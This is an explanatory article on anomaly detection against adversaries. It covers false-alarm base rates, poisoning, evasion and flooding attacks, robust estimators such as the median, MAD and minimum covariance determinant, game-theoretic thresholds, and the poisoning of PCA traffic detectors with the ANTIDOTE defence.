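# Anomaly detection against an adversary: robust statistics and game theory

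## How an anomaly detector works and what an adversary can do to it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that do not fit a learned model of normal data. Engineers apply it to jet-engine vibration and wireless sensor readings, and security teams use it to find intruders in computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) traces its use in security to an early technical report in which James P. Anderson suggested that an impostor on someone else's account would reveal himself by unusual hours or volumes of data. Anomaly detection is attractive because nobody has to describe the attack beforehand. The main alternative, a signature-based detector, compares traffic with a database of known attacks and misses any attack that is not in it.

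In security, unlike uses such as detecting a cracked blade in a jet engine, an opponent can study the detector, imitate normal traffic and tamper with the data the detector learns from. To counter this, robust statistics provides estimates that a limited share of bad data cannot shift far, and game theory provides detectors that remain a good choice when the attacker reacts to them.

### From benign data to an alarm

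Suppose a defender wants to protect a web server. The defender first collects a stretch of traffic that is believably benign and turns each event into a list of numbers, its features. These might include the duration of a connection or the number of failed logins. From the benign events the defender builds a model of normal behaviour. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study about the simplest model there is, the average of the training points:

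$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

The anomaly score of a new event $x$ measures how far it lies from the normal behavior the detector has learned. Here the score is the distance $\lVert x - c\rVert$ from the average $c$. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. More elaborate detectors replace the average with a richer model but follow the same steps.

Suppose a detector uses a single feature, the length of a request, and scores each request by its distance from the benign average of 200 characters. If the threshold is 300, a request of 450 characters scores 250 and passes. An exploit that needs 600 characters scores 400 and sets off the alarm.

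Such a detector has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign events that raise an alarm. The missed-attack rate is the share of attacks that raise none, and the detection rate is 1 minus the missed-attack rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Bolzoni, Crispo and Etalle write in *ATLANTIDES* that trained staff usually adjust the threshold by hand until both error rates look tolerable. They suggest starting at three quarters of the largest distance seen in training.

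### Why the false-alarm rate dominates

The two errors do not weigh the same, because attacks are rare. Take a million events a day, ten of them attacks, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. The 999,990 benign events produce about 1,000 false alarms. The attacks produce at most ten real ones. So at best one alarm in a hundred is worth having. In general, if $p$ is the share of events that are attacks, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

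$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}.$$

When $p$ is one in 100,000, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first, so raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of alarms that are real only from 0.7% to 1%. Then cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold as well increases it to about 9%.

Axelsson considered a small installation with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate near one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected the security officer to start ignoring them well before the share fell that low.

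Analysts' time limits how many alarms a team can investigate. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a single high-severity alert. At that pace, a thousand false alarms a day would take 167 to 333 hours, or the full shifts of about 20 to 40 people, though a team often has only two to ten. Many alarms need less time, but the order of magnitude explains why defenders work with a false-alarm budget (φ), the highest false-alarm rate they can handle. A team that can investigate 50 alarms a day from a million events has a budget of 0.005%.

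Field data support this arithmetic, though alert volumes vary widely with an organisation's size and tuning. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest near 1,000, but notes other reports of well over 10,000. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's tools raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. These figures come from one site with an unusually open network. Missed attacks matter as well as false alarms, since the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

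Some of the disagreement in this field is about what counts as a false positive. Nearly half of the alerts at that centre were "benign triggers", in which the rule matched correctly but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as a scheduled scan by the organisation's own equipment. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found that practitioners regard most of their so-called false positives as benign triggers. Other interview research has concluded that false positives hardly trouble security teams. The distinction matters little for the budget, because somebody has to open the alert to learn that it was harmless.

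The effect of frequent false alarms on the people who read them is less well measured. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), participants sorted simulated alarms into true and false. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group's median precision, the share of alarms it called real that were real, was 47% lower, and it worked 40% more slowly. The scarcity of real alarms explains part of the drop in precision, but not the slowdown. Even the 86% rate is low compared with the figures above. Working analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts six cases from their own security operations centre, the unit that watches a company's systems. The analysts made the right call 83% of the time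 and gave the right reason 39% of the time. According to Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, analysts under sustained pressure start to suppress whole classes of alerts and skim by severity, which leaves gaps that a capable intruder can use.

### Poisoning, evasion and flooding

An adversary can go after the training data, the finished detector or the operator.

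Poisoning means planting data in what the detector learns from, so that a later attack looks normal. It requires little access. Kloft and Laskov assume only "append" permission, which lets the attacker send new data that the detector will learn from but not alter stored records. Anyone who can reach a public web server has that permission, provided the detector retrains on live traffic. In the earlier server example, the average request is 200 characters and the threshold is 300 characters from the average. Suppose the detector keeps a running average with the weight of 1,000 requests. The attacker sends a harmless request of 500 characters, which just passes and raises both the average and the limit by 0.3. After about 334 such requests, each placed at the new limit, the average reaches 300 and the 600-character exploit passes. Legitimate traffic arriving in between would pull the average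 back, so the attack's success depends heavily on the contamination fraction (ε), the share of the training data that the adversary controls. Training the detector only once, on vetted data, prevents this attack, but the detector becomes outdated as normal behaviour changes.

In evasion, the attacker changes the attack and leaves the detector alone. The attacker needs only control over the attack and some idea of where the threshold lies. In the example, rewriting the exploit to fit into 500 characters is enough. That may be easy or impossible, since the attack must look like normal traffic and still do its damage. If the system answers queries, the attacker can find the threshold by trial and error. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that recent techniques can fool a classifier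 of unknown design with typically fewer than 1,000 queries.

Flooding is a cruder attack, in which the attacker sends junk that is sure to set off alarms, either to hide the real attack among them or to wear the operators down until they switch the detector off. The attacker needs only the ability to send traffic. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes two tools, Stick and Snot, that automated flooding against signature-based detectors by reading the published signatures and generating packets to match. An anomaly detector can be flooded without that preparation, because a request of 5,000 random characters is enough to set it off. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) explains that flooding works because the channel from detector to operator has a fixed capacity. In the model of operators in *RADAMS* (2021), new alerts interrupt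 unfinished inspections, and some alerts are never inspected. A low false-alarm rate on benign traffic doesn't protect against flooding, because the flood isn't benign traffic. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce the number of alerts also makes evasion easier.

### What the attacker knows

Designers usually assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that the strength of a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker also has the trained model, because someone who can listen to the protected application's traffic sees roughly the same benign data as the detector and can train a copy.

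Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or none, with a range of grey-box attacks in between. They call black-box attacks the most practical. Even if fully informed attackers are rare, defending against them is useful because a guarantee proved against an informed attacker also covers an ignorant one, though the reverse is not true. The caution this requires may lead to false alarms or missed attacks on ordinary days. Defenders can still keep secret the outcome of a random draw they have not yet made, even under Kerckhoffs's principle.

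### Why past accuracy is a poor guide

Comparing two detectors on recorded attacks may not show which will work better against an attacker who adapts to them. Suppose one detector catches 95 of 100 recorded attacks, an average over attacks by people who were not facing that detector. The next attacker can copy one of the five attacks that got through, and the detection rate against that attacker may be close to zero. Ordinary learning theory assumes that future data come from the same source as past data, but an intruder has good reason to break that assumption.

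*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) proposes ranking detectors by their worst case. The intruder may change how often attacks occur, disguise a certain share of them completely, and make a certain share of harmless events trigger alarms. The evaluator compares the detectors' expected costs under the most damaging choice within those limits. This can reverse a ranking based on recorded attacks. A detector that catches 90% of recorded attacks but lets a skilled intruder disguise half of them ends up catching 45%, while one that catches 60% and lets the intruder disguise only a tenth ends up catching 54%. The method needs an estimate of how much an intruder can disguise, which Cárdenas and colleagues concede is hard to get.

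### Two principled responses, and heuristic hardening

Robust statistics addresses the average's sensitivity to extreme values. Among a thousand records, one request a million characters long raises the average length by about 1,000 characters but barely changes the median. Robust estimates generalise the median's resistance to such outliers. If the adversary controls no more than a fraction ε of the training data, the estimate is guaranteed to lie within a stated distance of the truth. Each estimate also has a breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can push it arbitrarily far off. Robust estimates protect against poisoning, but even a perfectly estimated centre doesn't stop an attack that stays under the detection threshold.

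Game theory models the attacker's reaction. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) define the attacker's payoff as the reward from the attack minus a penalty if the defender detects it, and they penalize the defender for false alarms. The table below shows a small invented example of a similar game. The defender sets the threshold low or high, and the attacker makes either a large attack, which only the low threshold catches, or a small one, which neither threshold catches. With a low threshold, the defender loses 2 from false alarms. If a large attack goes undetected, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 6. With a small attack, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains 2. If an attack is detected, the attacker's payoff is −2. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

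| | Large attack | Small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | −2, −2 | −4, 2 |
| High threshold | −10, 6 | −2, 2 |

A best response is the action that serves a player best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender sets a low threshold, the attacker's best response is the small attack, but the defender then does better with a high threshold. Against a high threshold, the attacker does better with the large attack, and the defender's best response to that is the low threshold. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. A stable pair does exist in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, so the opponent can know the probabilities but can't predict the individual choice. If the defender sets the threshold low half the time and the attacker chooses the large attack one time in five, neither can gain by changing strategy. This is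 a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, and the defender's average payoff is −3.6.

If the defender commits first and the attacker sees the odds of each threshold before acting, the solution of the game is a Stackelberg equilibrium. By setting the threshold low slightly more than half the time, the defender makes the small attack the attacker's best response and loses only about 3, compared with 4 for the best fixed threshold. A detector's exploitability is the attacker's payoff from a best response to it. It is 6 for the high threshold and 2 for both the low threshold and the even mixture, but the mixture loses half as much to false alarms as the low threshold.

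Most defenders rely on heuristic hardening: they adopt a defence because it stops known attacks, without a bound on what other attacks can do. They might add a rule after an incident or retrain on last month's evasions. Vassilev and colleagues describe many current mitigations this way. They cite a pair of researchers who bypassed ten methods for detecting inputs crafted to fool a model, and another team that circumvented 13 published defences by tailoring attacks to them. Real attackers are often less thorough. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that were deliberately disguised with cropped, masked or blurred images.

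## Robust estimates of centre, spread and subspace

A guarantee that bad data cannot move an estimate far must specify what the adversary may do to the data. Statisticians mainly use two such specifications, which differ in how much access the adversary has.

### Two models of contamination

Peter J. Huber's contamination model treats the training data as independent draws from a mixture,

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q ,$$

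where $P$ is the distribution of benign data, $Q$ is any distribution the adversary likes, and ε is the contamination fraction. Each record comes from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from $Q$ with probability ε. The adversary chooses $Q$ without seeing the individual draws and cannot touch the benign records. This roughly fits an attacker who can only send extra requests to a public server. An attacker who also watches the traffic can time those requests, and so does a little better than the model allows.

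In the stronger model, the adversary inspects all $n$ records and then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with anything it chooses. It can therefore delete data as well as insert it, for instance by overwriting the benign records that would have kept the estimate accurate.

In some systems, an attacker can replace records but not add them. *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022) studies electricity meters in a community of 200 houses. Every meter is registered with the utility and every reading belongs to a fixed time slot, so the attacker has to falsify existing readings, either by taking over some meters or by breaking into the server that stores the detector's intermediate results.

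### Mean and median under attack

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) defines the breakdown point in the replacement model as the smallest fraction of the $n$ records that an adversary must overwrite to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Overwriting one record is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is $1/n$, which is practically zero. The standard deviation has the same breakdown point. The median stays bounded as long as the adversary overwrites fewer than half of the records.

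The median absolute deviation (MAD) does for spread what the median does for the centre. It is the median distance of the observations from their own median:

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i\,\lvert x_i - \operatorname{median}_j x_j\rvert .$$

In normally distributed data, half the observations lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. Multiplying the MAD by $1/0.6745 \approx 1.4826$ therefore gives an estimate of the standard deviation.

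Suppose a detector learns from ten readings, eight benign and two planted:

98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 100, 101, 102, 160, 160.

The mean is 111.9 and the standard deviation is 25.4. A threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations is about 188, so an attack that produces a reading of 150 goes undetected. The median is 100 and the MAD is 1, so a threshold at the median plus three scaled MADs is about 104, which is low enough to detect the attack. Without the planted readings, the first threshold would have been 103.6 and the second would have been unchanged.

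The planted readings don't set off the first detector either, since 160 is well below 188. In a sample of ten, no value can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. An operator who cleans the training data with the three-standard-deviation rule would therefore find nothing to remove.

If the attacker also overwrites the readings of 101 and 102 with 160, four of the ten records are bad, and the robust threshold rises only to about 107. If the attacker overwrites one of the readings of 100 as well, half the data are bad and the threshold jumps to 263.

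An adversary can also break an estimate of spread by shrinking it to zero. Three of the eight benign readings above are exactly 100. If an attacker adds three more readings of 100, six of the eleven values are identical, so the MAD is zero and every reading other than 100 raises an alarm. The attacker needs to control only 27% of the data. The usual figure of 50% assumes continuous measurements with few ties, but many security features, such as the number of failed logins, are small whole numbers that often repeat.

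### What happens below the breakdown point

An estimate can be a long way off before it breaks down. Take benign readings that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, in Huber's model. The adversary moves the median most by placing all the planted data far out on one side. The median $b$ then solves

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(b) = \tfrac12 ,$$

where $\Phi(b)$ is the share of benign readings below $b$. With 10% contamination the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations. The same attack inflates the MAD, and the two errors together raise the threshold from 3 standard deviations to about 3.6. No other placement of 10% bad data can raise it further. With 20% contamination the limit is about 4.5, and with 40% it is 9.6, which would let most attacks through although the estimate has formally not broken down. Collecting more data doesn't help if the adversary's share stays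 the same.

The influence function describes the opposite extreme, a tiny amount of contamination at a single point $x$. If $T(F)$ is the value of the estimate on a distribution $F$, and $\Delta_x$ puts all its weight on $x$, then

$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\Delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the mean, this is $x-\mu$, the distance of the planted point from the true mean $\mu$, so a planted point does more damage the further out it lies. The damage to the standard deviation grows with the square of the distance, while the damage to the median and the MAD levels off. The table gives values for normal data with standard deviation 1. Efficiency is the precision of an estimate on clean data, relative to that of the best available estimate.

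| Estimate | Breakdown point | Influence of a point 10 standard deviations out | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 49.5 | 100% |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 | 64% |
| Scaled MAD | 50% | 1.17 | 37% |

The last column shows how much precision the robust estimators lose when nobody attacks. A median of 100 readings is about as precise as a mean of 64, and a MAD of 100 readings is about as precise as a standard deviation of 37. A defender with millions of records will hardly notice the loss, but one with only a week of data about a new server might.

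### Several features at once

Most detectors watch many features, and an attack can be normal in each of them separately but odd in combination. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of this. For an observation $x$, a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

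Suppose the number of requests and the number of bytes, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.9. An hour with many requests and many bytes, at (2, 2), has a distance of 2.1. An hour with many requests and few bytes, at (2, −2), has a distance of 8.9. For two features, a common threshold is 2.7, which 2.5% of benign, normally distributed observations exceed.

The distance is only as reliable as the $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ used to compute it. If 20% of the training data are an attacker's copies of the point (5, −5), the distances computed from the ordinary mean and covariance matrix change as follows.

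| Observation | Distance, clean training data | Distance, poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Planted record, (5, −5) | 22.4 | 2.0 |
| Later attack, (2, −2) | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| Benign record, (2.4, 2.4) | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The planted records and the later attack both fall below the threshold. Statisticians call this masking, which happens when outliers distort the estimates so much that they no longer look like outliers. The benign record at (2.4, 2.4) now exceeds the threshold and raises a false alarm, which is called swamping. With the ordinary mean and covariance matrix, a tight cluster containing a share ε of the records cannot have a distance above $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. At a threshold of 2.7, any such cluster larger than about 12% of the data therefore stays hidden wherever the attacker places it.

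Masking also occurs without an adversary. Hubert and colleagues examined measurements of 13 constituents in 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, while robust distances showed seven clear outliers. These outliers alone had produced an apparent correlation of −0.37 between malic acid and proline, whereas the robust estimate was 0.10.

### The minimum covariance determinant

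Those robust distances come from the minimum covariance determinant estimator (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the mid-1980s. It uses the $h$ records, out of $n$, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and ignores the rest. The determinant measures how much room a cloud of records takes up, so these $h$ records form the tightest cloud. Their mean is the estimate of the centre, and their covariance matrix, multiplied by a correction factor, is the estimate of the spread. In the single-feature example above, with ten readings and $h=6$, the tightest six are 99, 99, 100, 100, 100 and 101. Their mean is 99.8, which the planted readings of 160 don't affect.

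The choice of $h$ sets the breakdown point. For continuous data with $p$ features it is

$$\frac{\min(n-h+1,\; h-p)}{n}.$$

The first term is the number of bad records that forces at least one of them into the chosen subset. The second is the number the adversary needs to collapse the cloud onto a flat surface, where the determinant is zero. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) describes the two usual settings. Using half the records gives the maximum breakdown point of 50% but a rather imprecise estimate. Using three quarters improves precision but lowers the breakdown point to 25%.

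Using only part of the data makes the MCD considerably less precise. According to Hubert and colleagues, its variance estimates from half the data have an efficiency of only 6% with two features and 20.5% with ten. With three quarters of the data, these figures rise to 26.2% and 45.9%. A second pass recovers much of the lost efficiency without lowering the breakdown point. It computes every record's distance from the first estimate, discards the records beyond a cutoff, and takes the mean and covariance matrix of the rest. When the first estimate uses half the data, the second pass raises the efficiency to 45.5% with two features and 82% with ten.

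Finding the best subset exactly would mean trying every set of $h$ records, which is hopeless for all but tiny samples. Practical use of the MCD began in 1999 with an approximate algorithm, FastMCD:

1. Draw $p+1$ records at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Measure the distance of all $n$ records from that mean, and keep the $h$ nearest.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance matrix from those $h$ records, measure all the distances again, and again keep the $h$ nearest. This "concentration step" can never increase the determinant.
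4. Repeat from many random starts with two concentration steps each, then continue with the ten best subsets until the determinant stops falling, and return the smallest.

The starting sets are small because a small random set is more likely to contain no bad records. If the adversary controls 40% of the data and there are two features, a set of three is clean 22% of the time. With ten features, a set of 11 is clean 0.4% of the time, and about one run in six would have no clean set among its 500 random starts. With 20 features, nearly every run would have none. A contaminated start can still lead to the right answer, but this isn't guaranteed. The breakdown point applies to the exact MCD, whose subset FastMCD may not find. Estimation with thousands of features needs different methods, which the next section covers.

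The MCD also assumes that benign data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose a server handles web traffic during the day and backups at night, and the backups make up 30% of the records. An MCD fitted to half the data may use only web traffic records and flag every backup. It cannot distinguish a benign minority from an adversary's cluster. The standard cutoff for robust distances also tends to flag too many observations, as Hubert and colleagues note, especially in small samples. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) adapts the MCD to data with both continuous features and ordered grades, which could suit a log that records a byte count and a severity level.

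### How a subspace detector finds anomalies in network traffic

The best-known early test of these ideas in security was on backbone networks, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. A flow is all the traffic that enters the network at one node and leaves at another. A denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic, increases the traffic in one flow. Operators can easily measure only the total traffic on each link, which combines many flows.

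In 2004 Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed a detector that uses only the total traffic on each link. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on most links rises and falls together in daily and weekly cycles, so a few directions describe nearly all normal traffic. On Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes and 15 links between them, four directions captured most of the variance in 54 link measurements.

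Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, sets out the procedure. The detector subtracts the average $c$ from the vector $x$ of link totals. The first principal component is the direction along which the training data have the largest variance, the second is the direction of largest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the columns of the matrix $V$ are the first four components, the part of the traffic that they fail to explain is the residual

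$$r = (I - VV^{\top})(x-c) .$$

The anomaly score is $\lVert r\rVert^2$. A sudden surge in a single flow usually doesn't follow the pattern shared by the other flows, so it produces a large residual and triggers an alarm.

PCA picks the directions of largest variance, so an attacker can turn a component towards a direction by adding variance along it. Suppose the traffic on two links rises and falls together, each with variance 100 and with a covariance of 99. The first principal component is then at 45 degrees to each link's axis, and an attack that raises traffic on the second link 40 units above its average leaves a residual of length 28. If the attacker sends irregular extra traffic with a variance of 200 over the second link during training, the component turns to 68 degrees from the first link's axis, and the same attack leaves a residual of 15. A detector with a threshold of 20 would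 catch the attack before the poisoning but miss it afterwards.

Large accidents can have the same effect. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, studied a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European research network. A short but drastic event on Geant went largely undetected because it had tilted the normal subspace towards itself, and the distorted subspace also increased false alarms. They recommended filtering out large anomalies before applying PCA. Such filtering works less well against an adversary, who can spread the extra traffic over many time slots in small amounts.

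### Poisoning the Abilene detector

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested such an adversary on recorded Abilene traffic. Their attacker controls one entry node. During the training week, the attacker sends "chaff", useless extra traffic, along the flow planned for a denial-of-service attack the following week. The more effective of two schemes adds chaff only when traffic at the entry node is above average, and adds more when that traffic is higher. This raises the peaks, which creates a lot of variance with little extra traffic.

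On clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Chaff that raised average traffic on the poisoned links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% rise increased it to 24%. Giving the detector more principal components did not protect it.

Nelson describes a fuller evaluation on traffic collected between March and September 2004. The detector was trained on one week in August and tested on the next, two weeks chosen because PCA missed the fewest attacks in them. For the test, a large surge was inserted into each of the 144 flows in each of the week's 2,016 five-minute slots. The detector missed 3.67% of attacks without poisoning and 28% with 10% chaff, somewhat higher than in the 2008 study. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff. No real attacker could know this, so 38% is a rough upper limit for this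 type of attack. When the poisoning exceeded 20%, the detector's performance was close to random guessing.

An attacker could hide a surge in a few of the flows without any poisoning. The two flows that connected Chicago and Los Angeles lay so close to the normal subspace that even a large surge in them left almost no residual. A robust estimate of the subspace can remove such a blind spot only if the flow's own variance had pulled the components towards it. The robust method described below did remove it in this case, and neither flow stood out as vulnerable.

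### The ANTIDOTE repair

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence, ANTIDOTE, that keeps the design of the PCA detector but replaces its fragile estimates. ANTIDOTE uses the directions along which the data have the largest MAD, rather than the largest variance, because a burst of chaff in a minority of time slots has a large effect on the variance but little on the MAD. It also replaces the average as the centre with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the observations.

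Ordinary PCA has a fast, exact solution, but no efficient exact method exists for the MAD version, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-Grid, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid starts from one direction, tries a series of angles between that direction and each coordinate axis in turn, and keeps whichever gives the largest MAD. It then repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After finding a direction, it removes that direction from the data and searches for the next.

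The threshold needed repair as well. The original detector derived it from the assumption of normally distributed residuals, and Nelson found that the real residuals had much heavier tails. With the robust subspace, the old formula would have set the threshold so low that too much normal traffic raised alarms. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, to the squared residuals. If β is the intended false-alarm rate, the threshold is

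$$\theta = \hat c + \hat b\,\ln\frac{1}{2\beta},$$

where $\hat c$ is the median of the squared residuals and $\hat b$ is proportional to their MAD. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. For a β of one in a thousand, a normal distribution puts the threshold 4.6 MADs above the median and a Laplace distribution puts it 9.0 MADs above. How to set a threshold when nobody knows the tail is the subject of a later section.

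At any amount of chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as PCA. With 10% chaff from the realistic attacker, its miss rate would be around 14%, still nearly four times PCA's rate on clean data. To compare the detectors across all thresholds, Nelson used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random benign observation. By this measure, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than PCA when there was no poisoning, better from 5% chaff onwards, and better on most of the 144 flows at 10%. On the flows where PCA still did better, both detectors were nearly perfect.

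So the measured drawback was small, but Nelson's measure of false alarms probably understates it. Nobody had labelled the Abilene traffic, so the evaluation counted a moment as benign only if it lay close to a smooth forecast, and left out the 1% of moments in each flow that deviated most. The benign moments most likely to raise a false alarm are in that 1%. A team that can tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 0.005% would need to know how often the detector flags them.

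The gains also depend on which attacks were tested. The all-knowing attacker did the most damage to PCA but the least to ANTIDOTE, because that attacker had optimised the chaff against PCA. The evaluation included no attack optimised against ANTIDOTE. Nelson leaves open what the worst such attack would be, and what the best strategies would be if both sides treated the contest as a game. The team also chose PCA-Grid partly by trial and error, picking it from several robust methods because it held up best against their own attacks.

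The breakdown point offers less reassurance here than it seems to. The 10% chaff figure measures traffic volume and is a poor guide to ε, since each five-minute slot is one training record and a small addition is enough to contaminate it. The simplest scheme in the study, which adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times, altered roughly half of the records, and the MAD's breakdown point is 50%. This scheme worked as well against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, though it did far less damage to PCA than the informed schemes did. The theory limits how many records are bad but not how bad they are, so it is poorly suited to an attacker who can alter most records slightly. These tests also covered only a single training week; the section on detectors that keep learning covers slow poisoning over many weeks.

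The Abilene figures come from simulated attacks on one research network in 2004, so they provide little evidence about a detector's miss rate today. Later researchers have applied the same repair elsewhere. The detector of Bhattacharjee and colleagues learns its alarm thresholds by regression, choosing the value that minimises a total penalty, or loss, over past deviations. With a squared loss, a planted deviation influences the threshold in proportion to its size. The absolute loss and Huber's loss cap that influence. With the Cauchy loss, $\ln(1+(r/s)^2)$ for a deviation $r$ and a chosen scale $s$, the influence falls towards zero for very large deviations. In their tests on real meter data, the Cauchy loss performed best of the four under poisoning.

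## Robust estimation when the data have many dimensions

The Abilene detector used 54 link measurements. A detector that learns from the words in a request, or from the internal activations of a neural network, can have thousands of features. With that many, the robust estimators described so far become either inaccurate or too slow to compute.

### How small errors add up

The simplest way to extend the median to many features is to take the median of each feature separately. Suppose benign records have $d$ independent features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker controls 5% of the data. An attacker who places the planted records far out on one side moves the median of a single feature by only 0.066 standard deviations. But one record can be extreme in every feature, so the same 5% can move every median by that amount. By Pythagoras's theorem, the estimated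 centre ends up $0.066\sqrt d$ from the true centre. With 10,000 features that is 6.6 standard deviations, and a later attack in the same direction can go 6.6 standard deviations further before its distance from the estimated centre reaches a given threshold.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives this error as order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Ignoring constants, this is 5 when $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and $d$ = 10,000. Efficient methods can reduce the error on such data to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which is about 0.09 for the same $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of features.

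The spatial median, which ANTIDOTE uses as its centre, has the same weakness. If every record pulls on the estimate with equal force at any distance, the spatial median is the point where the pulls cancel out. Planted records that all lie in one direction pull with a combined force of $\varepsilon$. Once the estimate has moved a distance $b$, the benign records pull it back with a force of only about $(1-\varepsilon)\,b/\sqrt d$, because most of each record's pull is at right angles to the shift. The two forces balance at $b \approx \varepsilon\sqrt d/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 5.3 in the example.

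Removing distant records before averaging doesn't solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all benign records lie between 98 and 102 standard deviations from the true mean, because the deviations in all the dimensions add up. An attacker can put every planted record at a distance of 100, all in the same direction. None of them is unusually far away, but if they make up 5% of the data, they move the average by 5 standard deviations.

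### The Tukey median and its cost

The Tukey median takes every direction into account. A point's depth is the smallest number of records on one side of any flat surface through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Taking the median of each coordinate separately uses only $d$ directions, so it misses the diagonal along which thousands of small shifts add up.

For normally distributed data, the Tukey median's error is of order ε in any number of dimensions. No estimator can improve on that order, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this by taking two normal distributions whose means are about ε apart and adding different planted data to each, so that the two mixtures are identical. No one can then tell from the mixture which mean is correct.

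Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find a method that is both exact and fast in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an equally accurate alternative that combines ordinary medians along a grid of directions, but the number of directions grows exponentially with $d$. Even for Abilene's 54 measurements, $2^d$ is about 18 quadrillion. Faster approximations exist, but they lose accuracy as the dimension grows. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) recall that Huber complained about this in 1997. He wanted methods that could handle a table of about 2,000 records by 50 features, which seemed to him to rule out all the recent proposals.

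### Why planted records give themselves away

In 2016 two groups found efficient methods for well-behaved data. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method still grows with the dimension $d$, but only as $\sqrt{\log d}$, which is about 3 for 10,000 features. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* gave a method whose error does not depend on the dimension.

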